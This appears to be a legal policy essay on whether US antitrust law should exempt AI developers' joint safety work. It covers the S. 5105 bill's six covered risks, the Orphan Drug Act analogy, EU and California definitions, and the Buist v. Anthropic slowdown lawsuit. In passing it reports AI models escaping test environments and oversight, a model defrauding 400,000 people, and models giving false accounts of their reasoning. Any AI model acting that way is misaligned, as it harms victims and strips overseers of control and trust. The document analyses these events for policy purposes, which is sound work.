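The best evidence that a legal definition can redirect research comes from medicine. The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 encouraged companies to develop drugs for rare diseases, mainly through a tax credit worth half the cost of clinical trials. Since an amendment in 1984, a disease has qualified if it affects fewer than 200,000 Americans. *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (Yin 2006) compares rare diseases with those just too common to qualify. As Congress intended, the number of new trials each year for long-recognized rare diseases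 rose by 68 percent on average. But companies also divided common diseases into subtypes small enough to count as rare. Yin estimates that about a quarter of the trials generated by the Act were for these artificial subdivisions, and that at least a tenth were relabeled trials that companies would have run anyway.

Two of Yin's comparisons make the estimate fairly convincing. After six diseases grew past 200,000 patients during the study period, new trials for those diseases as a whole fell by about 30 percent, while trials for qualifying subdivisions of them nearly quadrupled. Yin also found that doctors prescribed drugs approved for a subdivision of a common disease about four times as often as drugs for traditional rare diseases with the same number of eligible patients, which suggests that companies had a larger market in mind from the start. More than three decades after the Act passed,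 Herder (2017) noted in *What Is the Purpose of the Orphan Drug Act?* that a growing share of drug research and approvals fell under the 200,000-patient threshold.

An antitrust safe harbor removes a legal risk but pays no money, so it would probably influence companies less than a tax credit. The opportunity for relabeling would be similar, though. Regulators could check how many people had a disease, but not which patients the company hoped to reach. Enforcers would likewise know less about two AI developers' reasons for wanting a joint project than the developers themselves.

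The developers might also produce most of the evidence of danger. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) critiques a federal framework that OpenAI had proposed. Khan points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control, and argues that whoever designs the benchmarks largely decides what counts as dangerous.

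Relabeling need not involve a lie. American developers worry about distillation partly because a copied model does not reliably keep the original's safeguards, but the copy also competes with the original for customers. The Just Security article suggests that developers may need to coordinate limited initial releases to delay distillation, but acknowledges that this could resemble an output restraint. Such an agreement could both slow the spread of dangerous capabilities and protect its members from cheaper competition. Because the danger is real, a definition of danger cannot separate the safety benefit from the protection against competition.

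The Schiff-Banks bill addresses mixed motives by protecting only conduct whose "exclusive purpose" is to address a covered risk, with no more than an insubstantial part serving any other purpose. The companies must prove that purpose and their good faith, and a company that receives information must have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses of it. These are strong protections against a disguised cartel, but they could bring back the problem of the cautious lawyer. Most safety work also makes a product more attractive, and a lawyer who has to vouch that the commercial purpose is insubstantial may prefer to refuse. If Congress makes it harder to relabel commercial work as safety work, it is likely to discourage more honest projects too.

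### The breadth of the European term

Borrowing the term "systemic risk" from the EU AI Act would do little to distort joint work, because two developers could study discrimination or emotional dependence without tying their work to mass casualties. But the term could also protect a cartel. Because a model's reach counts toward systemic risk, two developers could agree to cap their user numbers and correctly say they were reducing that risk, even though the agreement would be an ordinary output restraint.

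A drafter could limit the European term to the four risks specified in the Code of Practice, which would bring it much closer to California's. Khan criticizes narrow definitions like the one in OpenAI's framework, which confines "safety" to the worst outcomes and leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud. Khan calls this defensible but also convenient for developers, because the omitted harms drive most AI regulation. That is a fair objection when the definition sets the scope of a duty, but in an antitrust privilege a narrower definition gives companies less freedom to act together, which may leave people outside the agreement better off.

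### Four tests of a definition

The same reversal affects how one should judge a definition. In April 2025, Arnold and Bernardo, two staff members of the Institute for Law & AI writing in their own names, proposed four tests to the experts advising Governor Newsom (*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2025). The tests are how closely a definition tracks the risk, how well it resists circumvention, how clearly companies can tell whether it applies to them, and how flexibly it adapts over time. They found compute thresholds did well on the first three but were less adaptable than definitions based on capability or risk.

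Arnold and Bernardo were writing about duties, which a company escapes by staying outside the definition. A compute threshold makes escape difficult because leading models take so much computing to train. But a company obtains a privilege by meeting the definition, and a compute threshold would exclude none of the companies whose agreements most concern antitrust enforcers.

| Test, applied to an antitrust privilege | 10^26-operation threshold | Catastrophic risk in SB 53 | Systemic risk in the EU AI Act |
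|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the risk | Fairly well, but misses efficient models | Well for the listed disasters, poorly for basic research | Includes the worst dangers and a great deal else |
| Resists circumvention | Poorly, since every leading developer qualifies | Moderately, since a claim needs a listed route and a large harm | Poorly |
| Clear | Yes | Clear numbers, but "foreseeable and material" and "single incident" are open to dispute | No |
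| Flexible | Yearly review, but only legislators can change it | Only legislators can change it, with no scheduled review | The standard for capabilities moves as the best models improve |

Khan mainly criticizes OpenAI's framework for being unclear. The framework uses "severe risk" in its provisions on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability without defining it. It also leaves "critical safety incident" undefined, and Khan compares that term to the reporting trigger in a 2022 federal cybersecurity law, which still had no settled definition four years later. SB 53 is clearer because it defines both of its main terms. Khan also writes that the state laws and the EU Code do not share definitions. The EU Code's definitions do differ from those in the state laws, but California and New York share theirs.

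A clear definition can distort behavior more than a vague one, because companies are more likely to act on it. Under the original Orphan Drug Act, a company had to show that a drug would be unprofitable, which was difficult and expensive. Companies hardly responded to the Act until Congress replaced that test with a limit of 200,000 patients. The clear number made the incentive work, but it also gave companies a threshold to design around. An antitrust rule with a vague definition of danger might distort very little joint research, because few lawyers would rely on it.

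## The case for definitions written for antitrust law

Congress could write new definitions for an antitrust exemption instead of borrowing California's or Europe's. The new definitions would be built around what competitors may do together rather than what a single developer must disclose. Congress did this for cybersecurity in 2015, and the Schiff-Banks bill follows that example for AI. Its supporters want to cover dangers that SB 53 leaves out, such as stolen model weights that nobody has used yet, and to attach conditions that would not belong in a disclosure law.

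### The cybersecurity law of 2015

In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies were hesitating to warn each other about hackers because their lawyers had told them that sharing information with competitors might raise antitrust concerns. In April of that year, the agencies announced that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing. According to Just Security, this left too much uncertainty, and Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act 20 months later. The act also protects companies from private plaintiffs, which the agencies' statement did not do.

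The act lets private companies exchange a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure", or help each other deal with a threat, if they do so for a "cybersecurity purpose". It defines all three terms:

- **Cyber threat indicator:** information necessary to describe or identify such things as malicious scanning of a network, a security vulnerability, a way of defeating a security control, or the harm from an attack.
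- **Defensive measure:** an action, device or technique that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability, without substantially harming other people's systems.
- **Cybersecurity purpose:** the purpose of protecting an information system, or the information on it, from a threat or vulnerability.

The first definition is particularly useful because it describes a kind of object, so an engineer can usually recognize a hostile internet address or a piece of attack code as an indicator without asking why a colleague wants to send it to a rival. The act also does not permit price-fixing, market division, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition.

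It is hard to tell how much sharing the exemption produced. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the government's automated exchange fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022. But the antitrust exemption protects companies that deal with each other directly, which they can do without telling anyone. The Just Security article says the act made the law far clearer, but concedes that the exemption may not have changed much about what antitrust law permitted. It gives no figures for sharing.

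The act was also temporary. It lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025 before Congress revived it through short extensions. A July 2026 summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, still described cyber threat-sharing as permitted by current law. The extension then in force was due to end on September 30, so the exemption's status in December depends on whether Congress renewed it again.

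Even when it is in force, the act covers few of the dangers that AI models pose. For example, a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent does not threaten any information system. Distillation is a closer case. A foreign developer that buys access to an American model and trains on its answers is misusing the service but may not be breaking into it, and the act excludes conduct that only violates a consumer service's terms.

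### From a 2025 draft to two bills

The Law Reform Institute's 2025 draft used the term "frontier model risk". In June 2026, Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered a similar exemption as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) has the heading "Collaboration on frontier model risks", but its operative term, "covered artificial intelligence security risk", is not limited to frontier models.

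Schiff and Banks filed a close relative of Latta's text as an amendment to the Senate's defense bill on July 13, printed in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026). On July 23 they introduced a revised version as a separate bill, S. 5105, while Latta and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced a companion bill, H.R. 9914, in the House. The wording changed considerably in those five weeks:

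| | Latta amendment, June 18 | Schiff-Banks amendment, July 13 | S. 5105, July 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected conduct on delays | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate a delay | Same | Coordinating a delay or agreeing to one |
| Who receives advance notice of a delay | Attorney General and FTC | Attorney General | Head of the Justice Department's antitrust division |
| What must have an exclusive purpose | The use of the information or assistance | The information or assistance | The action |
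| "Distilled" appears in the foreign-state risk | No | No | Yes |
| Harm to infrastructure includes harm to national economic security | Yes | Yes | No |

The change in how the text treats delays matters most. The earlier texts protected developers that exchanged information to plan a joint delay, but a plaintiff could have argued that the promise to delay was a separate, unprotected act. S. 5105 expressly covers the agreement to delay.

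Latta's version also gave enforcers more power. Companies lost their exemption if the Attorney General or the FTC determined that they were acting in bad faith or "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Two developers could have started a project with one administration's approval and lost their protection under the next. Under S. 5105, the Attorney General has to make the case in court, which makes the exemption more reliable for the companies but gives the government somewhat less control over them.

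### The six covered risks

The U.S. Senate bill defines a covered risk as the "potential" for AI to do at least one of six things:

1. **Foreign states:** be stolen, distilled, weaponized, trained, developed or deployed by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an entity that one of them owns, controls or directs, in a way that significantly threatens national security.
2. **Weapons:** make it substantially easier to develop or deploy an offensive cyber weapon, or a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear one.
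3. **Critical infrastructure:** disrupt or degrade it, or cause its operators to lose control of it, in a way reasonably likely to have a significant impact on security or on national public health or safety.
4. **Loss of oversight:** substantially reduce the ability of the people responsible for the AI, including its developer, users, evaluators and government agencies, to monitor, control, contain or shut it down.
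5. **Self-improvement:** improve AI capabilities autonomously, or substantially facilitate such improvement, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the four outcomes above.
6. **Unauthorized access:** be vulnerable to access that creates a substantial risk of any of the other five outcomes, or that benefits one of the four named states or happens under its direction.

Unauthorized access includes copying a model's weights, querying the model systematically to distill it, and corrupting it with a backdoor or manipulated data.

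The bill's six risks, unlike catastrophic risk in SB 53, don't depend on a number of casualties, a dollar amount or a single incident. The bill also sets no minimum for training compute, so a startup with a small but dangerous model gets the same protection as OpenAI.

S. 5105 covers loss of oversight even if nobody is hurt. Developers that shared information about how OpenAI's models escaped before the Hugging Face attack would be working on a covered risk, although the attack fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 53 also lists evasion of control, but only as a way a model could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

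S. 5105 also covers weapons assistance more fully. It covers a model that substantially helps build an offensive cyber weapon, whoever is directing the model, while SB 53's cyberattack route probably excludes a hacker who supervises the model at every step. Under S. 5105, developers could also discuss a theft of model weights before the thief had used them, at least if the thief worked for one of the four states or the stolen model could do serious damage.

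The bill's definition may reduce the drift toward research tied to specific disasters. For example, the earlier project on why models give false accounts of their reasoning could plausibly count as work on loss of oversight, because a model is harder to monitor when its developer can't trust those accounts.

The new definition is narrower in one respect. SB 53 lists murder, assault, extortion and theft by an unsupervised model, while S. 5105 lists no ordinary crimes. The model that defrauded 400,000 people of $1.2 billion would not be a covered risk unless it also had one of the six effects, for example because a hostile state carried out the fraud. Two developers that wanted to exchange data on the accounts behind the fraud would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law.

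### Conditions on the exemption

S. 5105 exempts two kinds of conduct. Developers may exchange information or assistance relating to a covered risk, where assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff. They may also agree to delay or limit the release, use, training or testing of AI to reduce a covered risk. The 2015 act is a precedent for the exchanges but not for such agreements, since it did not allow software companies to agree to hold back their products.

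The purpose of an exchange must be to protect against, identify, evaluate, test, analyze, prevent, investigate or mitigate a covered risk. These verbs describe safety work more directly than anything in the California or New York laws. This must also be the only purpose, except for an insubstantial part of the action.

The internal controls that the bill requires of recipients could matter a good deal. Suppose one developer sends another a list of accounts it suspects of distillation. Some of those accounts will belong to honest business customers, so the recipient would need to keep the list away from its sales staff.

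The exemption is an affirmative defense, so the companies have to raise it and prove their good faith and exclusive purpose by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not). The 2015 act requires a cybersecurity purpose, but not an exclusive one.

Before coordinating a delay, developers must send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they don't have to wait for an answer. The department may use the notice only in deciding whether to seek an injunction and must withhold it from the public, so customers might never learn why a product was late. Felstead had proposed a transparent, time-limited process for output restraints, but S. 5105 provides for neither publicity nor a time limit.

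The Attorney General can ask a court to stop the conduct. In that case the exemption fails if the companies cannot prove their good faith and purpose, or if the Attorney General shows that the conduct is reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. A court could therefore stop even a sincere safety agreement. Suppose three American developers postpone their next models for six months while a developer under the Chinese government's control catches up. The Attorney General could argue that the delay had increased the foreign-state risk by more than it had reduced the other risks. A judge would have to weigh, for example, a somewhat safer American model against a stronger Chinese one, and the bill provides no method for doing so.

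### The supporters' reasons

Distillation is the sponsors' main example. According to Schiff's office, Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, and OpenAI and Google have released similar reports. Each developer sees only the traffic on its own service, so an operation that spreads its accounts over several services can look small to each of them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has identified information that companies could usefully pool, such as account details, network origins and hashed prompts (prompts converted into codes that can be matched without reading the text).

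This is a strong case for exempting information sharing, because the information is technical, has an obvious security use, and could be exchanged by rivals without agreeing on anything about their products. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped shrink that lead to between four and six months. The Forum's members have both a commercial and a security interest in keeping the lead.

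The argument for protecting delays is based on competitive pressure. A June 2026 executive order called for developers to voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. According to the Just Security article, several developers might be willing to allow more time, but each could fear losing customers if it did so alone. They could solve this problem by agreeing on a longer period, but a court might well treat the agreement as an output restraint and condemn it under the per se rule.

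A statutory exemption could also let companies warn each other faster, because their lawyers could approve whole categories of exchange in advance. A researcher who finds a new way to get past a model's safeguards may want to warn a counterpart at another company the same day, but a Justice Department business review can take months, and notification under the NCRPA is better suited to formal ventures than to phone calls.

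The bill has unusually broad support. The Office of Senator Jim Banks's *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies Combat* (2026) quotes Google, the Heritage Foundation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and a cybersecurity network for the health sector, among others. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argues that companies able to coordinate without legal risk will "lose the excuse for staying silent". This should appeal to anyone who suspects that developers have commercial reasons for not sharing information and blame antitrust law instead. If they still shared little after Congress had exempted them, antitrust law could not be the reason.

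Sponsors quote supporters in their press releases, but others are more skeptical of antitrust relief for AI companies. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's reaction to the companies' request for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

### Objections to the drafting

The word "potential" in S. 5105 sets a very low bar because it does not require any particular likelihood, whereas SB 53 requires a risk to be foreseeable and material. Some of the six risks contain their own limits, such as "substantially facilitate", but part of the sixth has almost none. Under that part, a model qualifies if it could be vulnerable to unauthorized access that benefits China, even if the access causes no harm. Nearly any commercial model, including one that only corrects spelling, could meet that test.

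A defender could fairly reply that developers don't know how likely a danger is until they have studied it, so a high threshold would block the most useful early work. But if nearly every model poses a covered risk, the definition of risk excludes very little, and distinguishing safety work from a cartel depends almost entirely on the purpose test.

The purpose test is much easier to apply to an exchange than to a delay. If two developers exchange 200 pages of test results and three of those pages discuss sales, a court can see that the commercial part is insubstantial. A six-month delay can't be divided this way. The whole delay might both give engineers time to fix a safeguard and let each company earn more from its existing model, and the companies may have wanted both effects. That makes it hard for a court to decide whether more than an insubstantial part of the "action" serves another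 purpose, which is the test in S. 5105.

Proving purpose is also expensive. A plaintiff would ask for emails, meeting notes and testimony from executives, and a court could seldom resolve a dispute about motives without that evidence. An honest developer might win under the exemption, but only after two years of litigation. A cautious company lawyer would prefer a rule that ended the case at the start, and a definition based on the type of information might do that. The 2015 act comes closer to such a definition with its category of cyber threat indicators. S. 5105 has no equivalent, since it protects any information "relating to" a covered risk.

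Congress could fix part of this problem by listing technical information that developers may always exchange, such as account identifiers linked to distillation, methods for getting past safeguards, and results of weapons tests. It would have to update the list as models changed, and it could keep the purpose test for everything else.

The bill's limits on cartel conduct also have a gap. Banks's office says the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, market allocation, monopolization and boycotts, but in the text that prohibition applies only to exchanges of information or assistance, not to coordinated delays. The difference has a practical reason, since an agreement not to supply a model can look very much like a boycott, and a ban on boycotts might cancel the exemption. But developers could then try to defend an agreement to withhold their models from a whole class of customers as a limit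 on "deployment" or "use", although they would still have to prove an exclusive safety purpose. An express ban on dividing up customers would be safer, and it would still allow a delay that applied to everyone.

The list also omits customer lists and plans for future competition, which the 2015 act's list includes. Developers can hardly coordinate a delay without discussing their release plans, so the bill could not ban such discussions completely, but it could ban them in exchanges unrelated to a delay.

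Supporters may be reading the bill too broadly. Google's statement welcomes collaboration on standards and benchmarks, but S. 5105 doesn't mention either. A shared test of whether models help people make pathogens would probably qualify as evaluating a covered risk, but a benchmark for general accuracy or speed probably would not. Companies that assume the exemption covers all their technical standards could find that some of their joint work is still subject to antitrust law.

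### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Neither bill appears to have become law. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) recorded that the Senate bill was referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July. The House bill went to the House Judiciary Committee. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) listed five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors in the House.

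The defense bill may be a quicker route, since Congress passes one nearly every year. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the bill. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with a Senate committee's version.

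The final contents of the year-end package still seemed open on December 3, when Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) described lawmakers' efforts to include restrictions on chip sales to China. The package could still include an AI exemption. Its wording would matter because a version based on the June or mid-July text would protect discussions about a joint delay without clearly protecting the agreement to delay.

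## The case against any protected category

Some critics think Congress should not pass any antitrust exemption for AI safety. One group argues that existing law already allows genuine joint work, so a special rule would add little. Another argues that a special rule would do harm, because the companies best placed to use it are the few that lead the market and would gain most from a cartel. The two objections are compatible, but a definition of catastrophic risk would serve a different purpose under each.

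### The room that existing law leaves

In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Six of the seven experts it quoted opposed a statutory exemption, and four of those six wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies instead. The answers are anonymous, so readers cannot tell which of the experts advise AI companies.

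The panelists had several reasons for not wanting Congress to write an exemption. One doubted that legislators could write a single exemption that was coherent and good for competition, but had little more confidence in today's agencies. Another thought a statute might lock in rules that new technology would soon make obsolete, whereas agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance. A third wanted the government to regulate AI models in advance, so that developers would not choose the safety policy.

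One panelist objected even to the Chamber's wording of the no-exemption option. The panelist thought the Chamber had conceded that safety could require some suppression of competition, which would encourage agencies and courts to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition. *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids that, and the panelist feared that agencies and courts would soon weigh other social goals against competition too.

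Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also argues that the law leaves developers more room for collective safety work than talk of a waiver suggests. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he describes several existing avenues for this work, which offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

The rule of reason may protect an ordinary exchange of test results well enough, and a longer research project could qualify under the NCRPA. Developers that want an answer about a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, the tool panelists mentioned most often.

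To get such a letter, a company describes its plan to the department's antitrust division and hands over the relevant documents. The division may then state whether it currently intends to sue. It normally publishes the request and its reply so other companies can learn from them. It reviews only proposed conduct, and it can change its position later. The FTC's advisory opinions serve a similar purpose, but neither they nor the letters stop a private plaintiff from suing.

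Cybersecurity offers a good precedent. In 2000, the division told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge an exchange of cybersecurity information in the energy industry, and the agencies relied on that letter in their 2014 policy statement. A similar letter about two AI developers' exchange of pathogen tests would give other developers a concrete example to follow.

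The usual complaint is that the agencies reply too slowly, and one Chamber panelist asked for "prompt (!)" replies. But the agencies can reply faster when they choose to. In March 2020, they promised to answer requests about COVID-19 health projects within seven days of receiving the information they needed. They could make the same promise for requests about AI security, although seven days is too long for a warning about an attack in progress.

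Another panelist suggested a standards body, which could write common tests without requiring members to promise anything about release dates. It would still need watching, because companies have used safety standards against rivals before. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's annual meeting with 230 new members to vote down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. They argued plastic was a fire hazard and won by four votes. The Supreme Court refused to shield the leading steel conduit producer from antitrust liability.

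That case supports the people who trust existing law, since a jury and the courts dealt with the abuse without any statutory definition of fire safety. But the process was slow, and the Supreme Court did not rule until eight years after the 1980 vote.

### The dispute of September 2026

The argument over an exemption intensified sharply on September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He argued that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and that commercial incentives could make its risks more acute.

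Amodei recognized the antitrust problem. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he wanted the US government to mediate discussions between developers, or at least permit them with a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favorably the same day.

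On September 14, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed the next day that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Also on September 15, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson responded to the idea with hostility, the first public sign of the Trump administration's view. Four subscribers sued on September 18. President Trump used social media to reject the calls for regulation, and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

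The requests for antitrust relief varied in scope. Amodei's essay asked for a waiver for conversations, while Law360 describes AI companies approaching Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. People who argue about "the exemption" may therefore have quite different proposals in mind.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned to principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. If Congress imposed a speed limit directly, the law would require each developer to slow down, and developers would have much less need for an agreement with their rivals.

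### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They make a single claim, under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, and ask for treble damages and an injunction. They allege that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. The plaintiffs cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

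The plaintiffs also allege less public coordination. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, reports their claim that executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement in July about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs also say that a working group of company representatives has met regularly since then.

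The agreement may be hard to prove. Praise for an essay is not obviously a promise, and since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) plaintiffs have had to plead facts that make an agreement plausible, not just parallel behavior. Musk's "Dario is right" doesn't commit SpaceXAI to anything specific. The plaintiffs have stronger allegations about Altman, because they allege that he committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan, and Lehane then confirmed weeks of joint work. A court would still have to ask what that work was, since several weeks of comparing test methods would not amount to an agreement to slow down.

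The alleged injury is also unusual. The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay partly for a stream of improvements, so a company that slows those improvements while charging the same price is selling less for the money. They call the difference a quality-adjusted overcharge, and do not claim that any price went up. To calculate the overcharge, a court would need to estimate how quickly each company would have improved its models without the agreement and what the missing improvements were worth. The plaintiffs concede that the effect on products has not yet appeared, because development takes months.

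Opponents of a protected category present Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. This is their most awkward argument for developers. If courts accept it, a cautious lawyer may tell executives never to mention antitrust law in public. That would be a pity, since enforcers learn about plans partly from companies that ask permission.

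Stan notes that the plaintiffs do not allege the safety concerns are fake. They have little need to under *Professional Engineers*. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, seems to share the concerns. He told the Associated Press that AI could "kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" between the largest companies governed its safety. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

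As of October 3, the court had not certified a class and the defendants had not responded. Their responses were due on October 14 and 15, and Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins was scheduled to hold the first case conference on December 23. No court appears to have ruled on the claim by early December. If a judge dismisses it for lack of an agreement, developers will still not know how courts would treat an explicit agreement.

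### A shelter for the leading firms

Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes Ferguson as saying that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. He thought they wanted barriers to entry to protect them from challengers. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

His suspicion is economically sound. A cartel of leading developers would struggle if a newcomer could release a better model and take its customers. Regulation that keeps newcomers out doesn't alone stop the remaining companies from competing with each other. But if those companies can coordinate and are also protected from newcomers, they can stop competing without losing customers to a new rival. The administration expressed the same worry when, as Law360 reported, it described the exemption bid as "moat-digging".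 In business slang, a moat is whatever protects a company from competitors.

The laws compared here may do little to protect large developers from new competitors. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act place their heaviest duties on the largest developers, so a startup faces lighter rules than OpenAI does. Ferguson's point would be stronger against a system that required government approval before any company could train or release a large model.

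Critics outside the administration have reached similar conclusions. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they propose a way to structure safety talks between developers until Washington provides better leadership. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, dismissed a "constitution" that AI leaders had signed to police themselves. She said big tech's attempts at self-regulation "have been a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). She wants Congress to help regulate AI.

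Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would benefit whoever was ahead, even if the person proposing it was sincere. This is a better argument than calling the safety concerns a pretense, because it does not require knowing anyone's motives.

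The EU's top antitrust enforcer had meanwhile presented competition between developers as a way to reduce risk. Amodei's essay gives this some support by describing Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. Competition probably does reduce dangers that customers can see. For example, a bank will leave a developer whose model leaks its data. But the bank has little reason to pay more for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a nerve agent, because the harm would fall on other people. For such dangers, competition on price and speed could easily increase the risk.

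One compromise would protect some joint work but deny protection to the largest firms. Andreessen Horowitz's *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) proposes safe harbors for sharing tests and warnings about misuse, among other things, but none for companies with market power in highly concentrated industries. The agencies could measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all the companies. The 2023 Merger Guidelines treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and a market split equally among four developers would score 4 × 25², or 2,500.

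This rule would make a cartel of leading AI companies much less likely. It would also withhold protection from the companies whose models are probably the most dangerous, even if they only wanted to compare pathogen tests. The AI startups that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in would keep the safe harbor, while their biggest rivals would lose it.

### Whether uncertainty deters useful work

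Supporters of an exemption reply that existing law may permit safety work, but that companies are too afraid of a lawsuit to do it. The most direct evidence is Chris Meserole's testimony, quoted earlier, about the conversations on distillation that members of the Frontier Model Forum avoided. Meserole runs the Forum, where those conversations would take place, so he is well placed to know.

Identifying distillation and countering it raise different legal problems, however. Comparing ways to recognize a suspicious account looks fairly safe under the rule of reason, so lawyers who discouraged it were probably too cautious. Countering distillation could mean several developers agreeing to cut off the same customers, which may be an illegal boycott. If antitrust law deterred developers from discussing such an agreement, it may have worked as intended.

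Other evidence is less direct. Just Security quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that without guidance or a safe harbor, companies' lawyers would be unlikely to allow "any significant cooperation or communication" between ordinary employees of rival developers. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. These tests don't quite refute the prediction, since a formal project between two companies is different from informal contact between researchers. But they do suggest that developers can overcome their lawyers' reluctance when they want to cooperate strongly enough.

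Andreessen Horowitz similarly distinguishes companies by size. In its view, uncertainty now discourages sharing information about crime committed with AI, but the burden falls mainly on startups, and large companies have often kept collaborating. Its example is Microsoft's adoption of a Google standard for connecting AI agents. That was a commercial project, so it is weak evidence about safety work, but the general point is plausible.

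The events of September also count against the strongest claims that fear of antitrust liability deters joint safety work. Altman publicly declined to wait for an exemption, and by then OpenAI had been working with two of its main rivals for weeks. But the subscribers sued within a week of Amodei's essay, which gives company lawyers who had warned about private plaintiffs a much better example to cite.

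Most of these sources have a stake in the outcome. The Forum's members would benefit from protection, the Just Security article comes from people who helped shape the Schiff-Banks bill, and Andreessen Horowitz has investments in startups to protect. Two sources with less at stake partly support them. One is the agencies' 2014 finding about cybersecurity, and the other is a Chamber panelist who opposed an exemption but accepted that the lack of one "risks chilling procompetitive conduct." Because the panelist opposed an exemption, that concession carries more weight than another complaint from someone who would benefit from one.

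Antitrust law probably deters some joint safety work, especially quick, informal exchanges and work by small companies. But nobody seems to have counted the projects that developers abandoned, or separated the effect of antitrust fears from that of ordinary rivalry. A developer could improve the evidence by asking the Justice Department for a business review of one narrow exchange, such as a list of accounts linked to distillation. If the department refused or took a year to reply, the case for a statute would be much stronger. The Just Security article considers reviews too slow, but it does not mention any AI developer that has tried one.

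The argument that fear of lawsuits discourages safety work also supports protecting information exchanges more than it supports protecting joint delays, because a developer needs another company to share a warning with but can stop work alone. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had escaped from a test environment. A company that stops alone may lose customers, but competition causes that loss, and clearer guidance on existing law would not prevent it.

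### The role left for a definition

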